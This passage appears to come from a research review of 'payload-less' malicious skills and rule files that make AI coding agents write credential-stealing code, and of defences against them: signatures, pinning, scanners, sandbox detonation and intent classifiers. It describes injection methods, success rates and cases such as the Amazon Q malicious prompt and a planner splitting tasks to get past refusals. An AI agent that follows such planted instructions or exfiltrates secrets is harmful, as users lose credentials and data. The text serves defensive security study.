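None of the three models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and GPT-5.4 mini is a small model in its family. Newer models might recognise more of the skills as malicious, but they might also be better at writing the code and working out which data the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues expect the weakness to persist because they attribute it to models confusing data with instructions, which they call an architectural constant. Three models are too few to establish such a constant, and the explanation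 fits skills poorly because a skill's text is all instructions.

Finally, the containers had none of the protections that a large company might add, such as a firewall that blocks connections to unfamiliar addresses or security software that can stop the agent's program while it runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but say that many people run OpenClaw on personal machines with little protection. That is a reasonable defence of the result for individual users, but the rate inside a well-defended company remains unknown.

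### Descriptions of attacks in coding assistants

An earlier experiment by a different team is close to a second test. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) placed malicious text in coding rule files, which developers often download to tell an AI code editor how to work on a project. They based the text on Atomic Red Team, a public library of security tests that pairs descriptions of attackers' actions with the commands that perform them. They gave the agent an edited description and kept the matching command to check what the agent did.

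This produced 314 texts. Someone could inspect the rule file, but most of the texts in it described an action without giving the command. Some named a tool to use or a file to change. The user asked the agent to refactor a codebase (reorganise its code without changing what it does).

In the editor Cursor, with the model chosen automatically, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases across five projects. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also compared editors and models on one of those projects. The lowest rate was 41.1%, for GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the same model in Cursor, the attacks succeeded in over 70% of cases, so here too the surrounding software changed the result substantially. The researchers had set both editors to run commands without asking, and the rates apply to developers who do the same.

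An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command similar enough to the expected one. To see whether this standard was too generous, two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. The automatic marking was right in 99.1% of the results they checked, and 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action.

A larger difficulty is that some of the actions are harmful only in context. Texts that asked the agent to look around the system succeeded 91.1% of the time, but this category includes listing the machine's environment variables, which developers do for ordinary reasons. Sending data out of the machine had the lowest success rate of the 11 categories, at 55.6%, based on only nine texts. That figure is the most comparable to the theft cases in the payload-less study, and it falls within that study's range for complete leaks.

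The agents also adapted their commands to what they found. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), by the same team, describes an agent that had to find cloud credentials. It first searched the entire disk, then narrowed the search to users' home folders. The agents in the Nx attack were often less thorough. The team concludes that an attacker no longer needs a script written for the victim's machine.

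In a smaller test with 20 texts, Liu, Zhao and colleagues varied the user's request and the way the malicious text was presented. Changing the request made little difference, with 15 to 19 of the 20 attacks succeeding, but changing the presentation produced between 0 and 19 successes. The high success rates in the main experiment therefore apply to one way of presenting the instructions, and another could have made the same agent look safe.

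In another experiment, the agent was instructed to write the commands into a program file instead of running them in the terminal. On one project, 88.2% of the 314 runs produced a file containing malicious commands. A scanner can inspect such a file, but only after the agent has written it, long after any check on the rule file.

### Whether ready-made code works better

An attack that leaves out the code may be harder to detect, but it relies on the agent to write working code and not refuse. Skill-Inject, a benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, gives an idea of how much this reliance hinders the attack. It pairs malicious instructions with user tasks to make 202 test pairs, and compares two ways of delivering the harm. In one, the skill directs the agent to a malicious script in the skill's folder. In the other, the attacker only adds text to SKILL.md. Some of that text contains commands,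 so this version isn't strictly payload-less.

Attacks with a script succeeded more often than attacks written only in text. For instructions whose harm depends on the circumstances, the success rates were 71.8% with a script and 53.8% with text. For instructions that no agent should ever follow, they were 62.8% and 53.7%. Schmotz and colleagues found that agents often ran a script without first reading it, whereas the model saw harmful text as soon as it opened the skill. Giving up the script thus lowered the success rate by 18 points in the first group and 9 in the second, a modest loss for the attacker if scanners are good at catching scripts.

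The choice of model made a much bigger difference. In single attempts with plainly harmful instructions, the attack success rate ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. For most models, it rose when the attacker could try several variations. Neither size nor general ability predicted how vulnerable a model was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is larger than Haiku, followed 46.3% of these instructions, while Opus 4.5, the largest of the three, followed 15.9%.

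Without a security policy, agents carried out the context-dependent instructions at rates from 41.0% to 79.0%, but doing so is not clearly wrong when no policy forbids it. Runs with a policy that forbade the action give a clearer measure. Adding the policy lowered the average rate across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%, so the agents took the rule into account but still broke it about a quarter of the time.

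Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, studied an intermediate case between scripts and plain prose. They put malicious code in the examples and configuration templates of a skill's documentation, a technique called DDIPE. An agent that treats an example as the recommended way to do a job may copy it into its own program and run it. Scanners can look for the malicious code because it is in the documentation, and SkillScan caught 90.7% of their 1,070 skills, close to the 91.61% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same technique.

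Across eight combinations of model and framework, agents ran the malicious code in 2.3% to 27.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the lowest rate. Qu and colleagues also gave it 1,070 plain-text instructions that openly ordered a harmful step, and it carried out none of them.

This 0% and the payload-less study's finding that plain text led to complete leaks in at least 28% of theft cases can both be right. Liu and colleagues, who ran the payload-less study, tested no Claude model, and their skills did not order the agent to do something openly harmful. Qu and colleagues describe their own plain-text baseline as weak and say that stronger versions might narrow the gap. Their result shows that a well-trained model in a well-defended framework can refuse openly harmful orders, but not how it would treat an instruction that resembles routine work. Running the 12 payload-less skills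 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code would test that more directly than either study does.

The same study adds to the evidence that frameworks matter. When Qu and colleagues moved GLM-4.7 from Claude Code to OpenHands, a framework that relied on the model's own safety training, the rate at which it ran malicious code rose from 2.4% to 27.1%. They describe a framework's protections as nearly redundant for a strongly trained model like Sonnet 4.6, since it ran only five attacks in OpenHands that it had refused in Claude Code. But Sonnet's overall execution rate still rose from 2.3% to 10.7%. Most of that increase must have come from attacks for which it had written the malicious code in Claude Code but not run it. The frameworks differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which protection made the difference.

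### What the user asked for

All of these experiments concentrate on the attacker's text. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attack fixed and varied the user's side, using four tasks, four styles of request and three sets of skills or rules. Their attacks did include malicious code, which they planted in 20 real software projects. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on these projects 1,920 times.

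The attack's success rate depended most on the task. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, 24.9% when the task was to install and build the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Agents running tests also warned the user less often than agents setting up the project. In one pair of runs on the same project, the agent examined a setup file and flagged the suspicious part, but when told to run the tests, it treated an equally malicious test file as something to execute.

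The style of request had a smaller effect. Very short, indirect requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%, with an uncertainty range from 2% to almost 50%. Zhu and colleagues give two incompatible explanations. In one passage, they suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and discover the malicious files. Their case study instead describes an agent that ran fewer tests and stopped before it reached the malicious code. If the case study is typical, brief requests protect the user only because the agent does less of the work.

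Only part of this carries over to payload-less skills. Malicious code in a test file can run just because the agent runs the tests, without the agent choosing to do anything unusual. A payload-less skill contains no code to run, so the agent has to write the harmful code on purpose. The user's task could still matter, for instance if it makes a request to report settings seem more or less relevant, but the table from the payload-less study averages over its 50 tasks and so doesn't show this effect.

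An agent can also cause harm while carrying out a harmless request, even if nobody has given it a malicious instruction. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built 300 such tasks for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Some tasks contained a malicious artifact, such as a script attached to an email. Others had no such artifact. For example, the user might ask the agent to forward a document that happens to contain confidential credentials.

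Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%, while most of the open models exceeded 90%. These figures count a task as harmful if any of three runs caused harm, so they are higher than single-run rates would be. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the requests to make the harm explicit, the rates fell substantially. The models could recognise these harms when the request mentioned them, but often failed to notice them while doing the work. When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step.

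Dividing the work among several agents increased the rate of harm. In one system, a planning model split the user's request into small steps and passed them to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. Ding and colleagues examined 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but that this system had carried out. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the original request again and in 79.1% when given the planner's list of steps. When they asked Sonnet to infer the user's aim from the steps and used its answer as the request, the rate was 86.1%. Even with the full list of steps and the starting screen, the model could not reconstruct the information that had led it to refuse.

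## The view that existing software-security checks are enough

A harmful command still has to run on someone's computer, however the agent came to write it. It must open files, start programs or make network connections, and security companies have decades of experience telling malicious uses of these actions from ordinary ones. Some researchers conclude that attacks involving AI don't need a new kind of defence.

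The best evidence for this view is *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in records from customers' machines. It found only 12 of them, and the company's products had raised alerts on all 12.

Most of the others had apparently never been used against anyone. Among them, Unit 42 found researchers' demonstrations, samples that companies had uploaded to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money.

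Unit 42 concludes that AI changes "how the code is authored, not how it executes", so methods that catch conventional malware also catch AI-written malware. In another article, Unit 42 argues that the techniques for breaking into a system depend on the technology of the victim's machine rather than the attacker's. For example, a computer keeps its passwords in the same places whether a person or a model wrote the command that reads them.

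The same reasoning applies to payload-less attacks. It may not matter that a skill contained no code when it arrived, because security software can still observe the command when the agent runs it. Recorded incidents partly support this argument. Nearly all the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected relied on conventional malware or other code, and monitoring software stopped the agent that tried to install function-color.

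### What the 12 samples were

Unit 42's records from customers' machines cover December 2024 to June 2025, so they can't include the Nx attack, which came in August 2025, or the skill format, which Anthropic introduced that October. They also can't include any sample among the 405 that first circulated after June 2025, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many did.

Seven of the 12 samples were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe was written partly with a model's help. Another was a fake recipe application, and one posed as a Dropbox installer. As Unit 42 describes the 12 samples, AI either helped the attacker before the malware arrived or served as bait, and none had a model write commands on the victim's machine. The claim that AI doesn't change how code executes is therefore based on samples that didn't use AI while executing.

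The search also began with fingerprints of known malicious files, which are of little use against code that differs from victim to victim. The survey is good evidence that much of what people called AI malware up to mid-2025 was ordinary malware, but it provides little evidence about how common payload-less attacks are or whether monitoring catches them.

Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells the detection products praised in the survey. It now also offers a separate product that scans skill packages before a company uses them, according to its *AI Skill Security (Preview)*. Selling both isn't contradictory, since a customer may want several layers of protection, but it suggests that Palo Alto Networks sees some value in inspecting skills before they reach a monitored machine.

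A more direct way to assess the view is to follow the setup skill from the first section through the checks in order. The skill consists only of prose. Suppose its author owns the support server and wrote the passage about diagnostic settings to collect passwords.

### Signatures and build provenance

The first checks apply when a publisher releases a package and a user downloads it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing one character produces a different hash. The publisher can sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

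Provenance adds evidence of where a package came from and how it was built. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework defines what this evidence should contain and how well a build system should protect it from tampering. Sigstore's tools sign software with short-lived certificates tied to an account or an automated build and record the signatures in a public log. On npm, provenance attestations link a package to the source repository and the build process that produced it.

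Records of where a package was built help against attackers who pretend to be someone else. A thief with a stolen publishing token can upload a package built on their own machine, but can't use the token alone to create a valid record that it came from the project's official build system. The records help only if the user's tools require them.

The setup skill passes signature and provenance checks without any forgery. Its signature is genuine, and the text is exactly what the author wrote. A provenance record would correctly name the author's repository. Such a record helps connect a compiled program's unreadable machine code to readable source, but a prose skill is already readable. Neither check examines what the instructions will make an agent do.

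Verifying that software comes from an honest publisher also doesn't guarantee that its text is harmless. In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to Amazon's Q extension for the code editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the project's build configuration had overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to commit the code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

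Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* describes the added code as an attempt to call Q's command-line agent. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the prompt was meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Like the Nx malware, this attack was only partly payload-less.

A syntax error stopped the added code from working, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. Checking the publisher's identity would not have stopped the code, because the extension did come from Amazon, and an accurate provenance record would have listed Amazon's own repository and build system. Requiring a second person to approve every change might have caught the problem earlier.

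The publisher can also lose control of its account. Pillar Security, another security company, describes a later attack in which an adversarial AI agent stole marketplace credentials from the makers of Trivy, a security tool. The attacking agent used them to publish a VS Code extension that launched several coding agents with few restrictions and prompted them to collect and send out credentials.

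### What knowing the publisher is good for

The best argument for signatures is that they let defenders respond after they discover an attack. AWS revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and told users to remove every copy, including modified ones. It also published the version's hash, which administrators could use to look for installed copies. Without reliable identities and version records, such a recall is much harder.

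Bans can also work, especially when a few people are responsible for many attacks. Two accounts uploaded most of the real malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' sample. If a marketplace can link uploads to one author, it can remove all of them once it has good evidence against a few, without analyzing each skill separately.

Somebody still has to discover the first few cases, and attackers can open new accounts. Evidence of identity can also mislead, as Unit 42's examples show. The fake recipe application had a valid code-signing certificate, which at first suppressed static detection. The issuer has since revoked it. The fake Dropbox installer carried a signature with Dropbox's name on it.

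Banning the setup skill would stop new installations once someone proved the theft. But it would be hard to prove that the author intended the theft, because the instruction mentioned only diagnostic settings.

### Pinning a package to a reviewed version

A package can be harmless when a user installs it and become malicious after an update. Commit pinning addresses this. In Git, which most software projects use to track changes, each saved snapshot of a project is a commit with an identifier computed from its contents. A marketplace reviews one commit and records its identifier, and the agent should then install only that commit until the marketplace approves another.

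Without a pinned version, users get whatever the publisher posted most recently. Red Hat (2026) describes this for Claude Code plug-ins, packages that can contain skills, commands and scripts. Someone who reinstalls a plug-in gets the code currently on the project's default branch, so a single malicious commit there reaches everyone who installs the plug-in afterwards.

Attackers have exploited updates. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that some cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, and stole access keys from developers' computers and automated build machines. Pinning the harmless versions would have kept users' copies from changing and given a reviewer a chance to inspect the added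 code. Static scanning is well suited to inspecting such code.

In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that pinning had been failing in four major coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plug-in's repository could make the request resolve to different code. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the reviewed version.

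Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless installed plug-in without the victim clicking anything. The marketplace could not fully solve the problem because the agent on the user's machine interpreted the pin that fixes a plug-in's version.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. By the time of the article, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents, Microsoft had not, and Google had said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR has an interest in the flaw sounding serious, since it sells its own marketplace for agent add-ons and says its customers were unaffected, but the vendors' patches confirm that the flaw was real.

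Even a perfect pin would not protect users from the setup skill, because the harmful sentence was already there when the marketplace reviewed the skill. If the reviewer thought the sentence was routine, pinning guarantees that every user receives it unchanged.

### Scanning prose for malicious code

The simplest static scanners search a package for patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Others first parse the code into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the code fit together. The tree helps them detect, for example, when a program reads a password file and passes the contents to a network function several lines later.

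*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine scanners made for skills. Five used only fixed rules about patterns or code structure, three combined such rules with a language model, and one used only a language model. One of the rule-based tools infers from code what a skill can do and flags anything beyond the permissions the skill declares.

The setup skill contains no program for these rules to parse and no suspicious command for them to match. A rule broad enough to catch it would also flag legitimate reporting. The two scanners in Liu and colleagues' study missed all 12 payload-less skills, though both usually caught attacks that included code.

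A real scan report suggests how such a skill might look to a reviewer. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *ads-landing* (2026) rates a skill as safe and labels it as containing no code. It also reports no access to sensitive files, no hard-coded credentials and no malicious network activity. Nothing suggests that this skill is harmful. But the setup skill would also contain no code or hard-coded credentials, and its text wouldn't reveal who owned the support server.

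Scanners often disagree about ordinary skills too. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Rivera, Appel and Paz) compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 public skills, and only 0.69% were flagged by all three. This makes a clean result from any one scanner less reassuring, though it doesn't show which scanner was right.

In Ji and colleagues' test on 622 real malicious skills, Cisco's static scanner caught 98.6% of the unmodified versions. This is probably the strongest result for existing checks against skills that attackers have published. But the skills came from Guo and colleagues' collection, so the result applies to the familiar kind of malicious skill and doesn't show how well scanners would detect one like the setup skill.

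### Instructions that changed after the check

A scanner can also inspect the whole package correctly and still miss part of what the agent will read. AIR showed this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, the skill offered to build web pages with Stitch, a real Google design tool, and told the agent to follow setup documentation at an outside address that AIR controlled.

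At first, the address led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tested rated the skill as safe. AIR got the skill into a repository with around 36,000 GitHub stars, then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. After people had installed it, AIR changed the linked page to one with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

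AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Next Web points out that nobody has independently confirmed this number, and that AIR was about to launch its own marketplace. But whatever the true number, the demonstration works as long as the scanners check only the submitted package and the agent later follows instructions on a page outside it.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the published skill and found no malicious line. A conscientious author might have written the same instructions for a new, fast-changing software tool. The important difference was the documentation link, which led to a site with the product's name in its address rather than to Google's own site. A reader who knew where Google hosted Stitch could have spotted this, but could not have seen what the page would later contain.

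The final step used a prewritten script, so the attack was not purely payload-less, but the changed page could equally have contained only more prose.

The content a skill links to can change without the author's involvement. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that web addresses skill authors had used as placeholders now redirect some visitors to scams. The pages behind those addresses could become dangerous while the skills' files, signatures and pinned commits stayed the same.

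### Which failures a patch can fix

Amazon could fix its error by giving its build token fewer permissions, and the makers of coding agents could fix theirs by verifying what they had installed. These are ordinary engineering errors with known fixes, so they are poor evidence that signing or pinning can't work. However, an agent remains exposed until its maker ships the fix and the user installs it.

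Linked pages that can change are harder to deal with, but a marketplace could require authors to include their documentation in the package, so that a pin would cover it. It could also record a hash of each linked page and make the agent stop if the page changed. Both options have drawbacks, since documentation changes for good reasons and an agent working from an old copy may use a tool incorrectly.

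Even if a marketplace made all of these repairs, the setup skill would still have a valid signature, an accurate pin and no outside instructions. It would also contain no malicious code, because the checks happen before the agent writes that code. Existing checks would therefore still have a structural gap against payload-less attacks, even if every check worked as its designers intended.

A better skill format might narrow the gap. Li and colleagues distinguish problems in the format's specification from problems that depend on how each product implements it. They count the lack of a binding statement of what a skill may do as a specification problem. Without such a statement, neither a user nor a scanner can tell whether a restriction on the skill fits what the skill needs.

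They compare skills with ChatGPT plug-ins, an older format that OpenAI discontinued in 2024. Each plug-in had to list its possible operations in a structured file, run on its provider's servers and go through review. A skill has none of these constraints by default. Developers moved on partly because plug-ins were harder to write and couldn't express complex procedures.

Requiring skills to declare their permissions would make surprising behaviour easier to detect. It would help less with the setup skill, whose author could truthfully declare that it reads settings and contacts a support server. The user would still have to know which settings the agent would send and who would receive them.

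### Running a skill with a real agent

In detonation, an analyst runs a suspect package on an isolated machine and records its behaviour to find what inspection missed. This normally works well on a program with a hidden purpose, because the program has to do something harmful to achieve that purpose. But a prose skill contains nothing to run, so opening SKILL.md on an isolated machine only displays text.

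The analyst therefore has to add an agent and give it a task. The agent can then write the missing code during the test, which makes this approach the most promising answer to the structural gap. Ji and colleagues built a system called SkillDetonate that works this way. They used OpenCode, an agent framework, with a DeepSeek model, and recorded the agent's activity at the operating-system level.

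SkillDetonate replaces the contents of sensitive files with markers, so an agent that reads a protected key file receives a marker instead of the key. It then tracks the marker through the agent's prompt, other files and running programs. It reports a violation if marked data goes to a network address that isn't on an approved list. It also reports a violation if the skill causes changes outside the folders where it may write, or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

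The system bases its verdict on effects rather than on the agent's opinion of the skill, so in principle it shouldn't matter whether the skill supplied the code or the agent wrote it. If the skill writes additional instruction files during the test, the system has the agent follow those too.

Ji and colleagues tested the system on 150 malicious skills from SkillJect and two disguised versions of each. It caught 96.7% across these three sets and wrongly flagged 2% of 150 harmless test cases. When they added a fourth set, disguised with another team's method, the detection rate fell to 94.8%. The system caught 87.3% of the 622 real malicious skills and their disguised versions.

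Cisco's static scanner, which takes fewer resources to run, had a higher detection rate than SkillDetonate on the unmodified real skills (98.6% against 87.6%). Disguising the skills reduced Cisco's rate to around 10%, while SkillDetonate's stayed above 83%. Detonation is therefore most useful when attackers try to avoid scanners, and a marketplace has good reason to use both methods.

The researchers also ran SkillDetonate without its tracking of marked data. It still caught 95.8% of the SkillJect attacks, but its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%. Without the tracking, a harmless skill that opened a sensitive file or used the network could look like one that stole data. Static scanners have the same difficulty with the setup skill. A detection system therefore has to track what data moved and where it went, as well as record the agent's actions.

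The running time seems manageable. SkillDetonate took about 153 seconds per skill, while Cisco's scanner took 21 seconds. At that speed, SkillDetonate would take about 119 days to test all 67,453 skills in the ClawHub dataset once on a single machine, or a little over a day on a hundred machines.

### What one clean test leaves out

Neither set of skills in these tests was designed to be payload-less. The results show that running skills with a real agent under observation can reveal hidden behaviour, but they don't measure how often this method would catch an agent writing a theft program from plausible prose.

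SkillDetonate's markers stand in for the contents of sensitive files, but most of the theft skills in Liu and colleagues' study targeted environment variables. It isn't clear from Ji and colleagues' description whether the system would notice secrets taken from there. This uncertainty matters particularly for the setup skill. Defenders could probably extend SkillDetonate by putting fake credentials in environment variables and checking whether they left the machine, but this would need its own test.

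The agent must also follow the harmful instruction during the test, so a cautious agent can make a dangerous skill look clean. In most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the instruction but didn't act on it. Others needed a server, an account or an access key that the test machine lacked, and a few ran out of time.

The choice of model and framework could reverse a test's result. In the payload-less study's Claude Code runs, GLM-5 ran the attacker's remote code in under 3% of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in nearly two thirds. If runs were independent, ten tests at GLM-5's rate would all miss the attack roughly three times in four. A user with MiniMax-M2.7 could then install the approved skill and be compromised on the first day.

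Whether a test exposes an attack also depends on the task. An agent may load the setup skill only when someone asks it to create a project, and the skill's passage about settings may seem relevant only if something goes wrong. The test machine also has to contain something worth stealing, as a user's machine would. Repeated tests with different models and tasks would improve coverage, but they can't include everything users will later ask.

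Sandbox tests can also miss an attack because of when they run. If a marketplace had run the June skill in a sandbox when AIR submitted it, the agent would have read Google's real documentation and probably done nothing harmful. With the setup skill, an agent might write harmless code during the test and code that collects passwords in a later session. The test inspects only the code written during that run, and other agents may write different code from the same text.

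A marketplace can't always tell whether a transfer is legitimate. If it leaves an employer's support server off its approved list, it may flag honest reports sent there, but approving the server for everyone may allow theft. A company that tests skills for its own employees can judge this better because it knows which servers it owns.

### Monitoring the user's machine

Monitoring software is the only existing check that operates after the user's agent has written the code. It records events such as programs starting, files opening and machines connecting to the network. It blocks activity that matches known attacks and looks for combinations of events that are unusual for that machine or company. Unit 42's argument holds for payload-less attacks only if this software catches them.

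In Unit 42's account of the fake recipe application, several clues together indicated that the file was malicious. Its certificate belonged to a signer seen on few of the organisation's machines, and its contents looked packed or encrypted. Palo Alto Networks' cloud service ran the file in isolation and classified it as malicious. The application reached more than 50 organisations, but Unit 42 says it never ran successfully on a protected machine.

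Those clues are mostly absent when an agent follows the setup skill. A familiar coding agent from a well-known company starts the command, and there may be no separate file to send for analysis. The monitoring software can therefore classify this as a trusted program doing what its user has permitted.

Monitoring software can still recognise some attacks, such as when an agent installs known malware, encrypts a large number of documents or starts deleting files. Unit 42's argument is reasonable for these cases, even when a model wrote the command. It is much weaker when an agent sends a few passwords to an unfamiliar support server, because this can pass for legitimate reporting.

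There is little direct evidence on how often monitoring would catch that case, since neither Unit 42 nor Liu and colleagues tested it. Researchers could run the 12 skills that carry no payload on monitored machines, alongside ordinary agent sessions that also send data out. They could then measure how many thefts the monitoring software catches and how much legitimate work it interrupts.

A company can help its security software by specifying which servers an agent may contact. The setup skill's transfer would then break a rule, even if the command looked ordinary and the agent was trusted. But the protection would then come from limiting what the agent may do rather than from recognising an attack.

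## The view that intent should be classified

The setup skill passes the existing checks because they scan for harmful code, and it contains only prose. Supporters of intent classification argue that if the harm lies in what the text means, a check has to assess that meaning. Language models can now do this for far more skills than people could review. Liu and colleagues end their study of payload-less skills by calling for a move from matching signatures to "semantic intent validation".

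Proponents of classifying intent argue that better pattern matching can't distinguish some malicious skills from harmless ones, because a skill that steals credentials can produce much the same code as one that fetches a weather forecast. The difference is whether the skill's job requires the access it uses.

An intent classifier is a model that reads some text or a proposed action and judges whether the advertised task and the user's request justify the actions and access involved. A weather skill, for example, needs to contact a weather service but not to read passwords. The classifier doesn't have to discover what the author was thinking. Classifying intent suits payload-less attacks because the code may differ from victim to victim while its purpose stays the same.

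Developers can put a classifier at three points:

| When the model checks | What it receives | What it returns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | The skill's text and files, sometimes with records of a test run | A verdict or risk score | The user's later requests, and linked pages that change |
| When text enters the agent's context | A file, web page or command output that the agent has just fetched | A warning or a block | What the agent will do with the text |
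| Before each action | The user's request, earlier actions and the proposed command | Approval or denial, usually with a reason | Code that the command calls but doesn't contain |

### Reading a skill before anyone installs it

Liu and colleagues propose that a marketplace require each skill's author to list the network addresses the skill may contact and the files it may read or change. Since an attacker can make the skill's description fit the list, a second model, isolated from the agent, would read SKILL.md and work out what actions its prose would lead to. The marketplace would block the skill if those actions went beyond the list. The model could also summarise the skill's real effects in plain language for the user to confirm.

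Liu and colleagues did not build this verifier or test it on their own 12 skills. It would probably stop a skill that declared no network access and then described an upload. The setup skill would be harder to catch, because its declaration could be truthful. The verifier would also have to predict how the agent that later reads the skill will interpret "diagnostic settings". In the partial leak that Liu and colleagues published, the agent took a similar phrase to mean the machine's name and operating system. A verifier that interpreted the phrase the same way would approve the skill, and another agent might then send the passwords.

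A model can judge a skill with more confidence if it also knows what happened when an agent used it. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) describe a three-layer system that combines evidence from the skill itself with evidence from its use. The first layer searches the skill with 58,674 pattern rules. Harmless skills trigger many of these rules, so a match counts only as evidence.

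In the second layer, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 uses the skill on an isolated machine for up to five minutes. The agent is told to carry out the safe steps, skip the unsafe ones and record what it skipped. Fixed rules turn the records into a score. Each suspicious pattern starts at 40, 70 or 100 points, which the system multiplies by a factor for the quality of the evidence. This factor ranges from 0.45 for a security remark with no clear source in the skill to 1.15 for behaviour that several independent records confirm. The total is the highest pattern score, plus a tenth of the sum of the others, plus a bonus of up to 15 for independent evidence, capped at 100.

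A cautious test agent can make a dangerous skill look safe by refusing its unsafe steps. This scoring partly solves that problem by counting a refusal against the skill if the refused step can be traced to the skill's own text. The agent still has to recognise the step as unsafe, and it might regard the setup skill's transfer as routine.

The third layer gives the verdict. A planning model assigns questions about the skill to smaller models, and an evaluating model weighs their answers and the other evidence against the skill's stated purpose. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 700 skills, 400 of them malicious, and held back 140 for the final test. They ran the third layer on those 140 with four different sets of evidence:

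| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill content only | 54 | 21 |
| Content and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Content and test-run records | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

Given only a skill's content, the model missed about a third of the malicious skills and flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Adding the test-run records reduced both error rates, so in this experiment reading a skill for meaning worked much better when combined with evidence of its behaviour.

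One of the five remaining false positives was a skill called research-lookup. It installs a vendor's tool by downloading and running a script, and it uses an API key to log in to the service it advertises. The system labeled the installation step benign in its own report, and the test-run score was below the malware threshold. The evaluating model still classified the skill as malicious, with a score of 92 out of 100.

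The results don't separate skills that carry code from skills that are only prose, so the detection rate for prose-only skills is unknown. The third layer alone took a median of 109 seconds with all the evidence. A marketplace could wait that long before publishing a skill, but it would be a long delay each time an agent loaded one.

### Using attention to find the important passage

A large model that reads every skill in full is expensive to run, and it can miss one harmful sentence among pages of ordinary documentation. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) use a small model to choose the passages that a larger one should judge. They reason that a planted instruction works only if it draws the attention of the model that reads it, and researchers can measure that attention.

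The Locate-and-Judge system splits a skill into passages (headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks). A model with half a billion parameters then processes the whole skill, with a prompt to understand the skill's operational instructions. For each token in the skill, the system averages the attention that token receives from the prompt tokens after the skill, across all attention heads in the model's last four layers. It adds up these averages within each passage and sends the five passages with the highest totals to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rates each one. The system flags the skill if any rating exceeds a threshold.

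In a laboratory test on 141 skills, 21 contained a planted malicious instruction. The small model's top five passages included the planted one in 18 of those 21 skills. Under a threshold set to avoid false alarms, the larger model flagged only 11 of the 21 and none of the 120 harmless skills. It often read the planted passage and judged it harmless.

Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, at an estimated cost of $34 for the larger model. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills flagged by Locate-and-Judge or by the larger model reading each skill in full. They confirmed 131 as malicious, including 82 that hid the attack behind an ordinary function. Locate-and-Judge had flagged 68 of those 82, and the full reading had flagged 37.

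One hidden attack resembled the setup skill. Its stated purpose was to prepare a project for deployment, and its instructions were to gather the project's configuration files and upload them to "team shared storage" without asking for confirmation. Those files included private keys and cloud credentials.

Etteib and colleagues report a precision (the share of flagged skills that were malicious) of 83%. That figure excludes 80 offensive-security tools and 121 skills on which the reviewers disagreed. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would be 47%. When two people with security experience can't agree on a third of the flagged skills after reading them in full, it is hard to see how a classifier could settle those cases from the same text.

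### Screening text as the agent reads it

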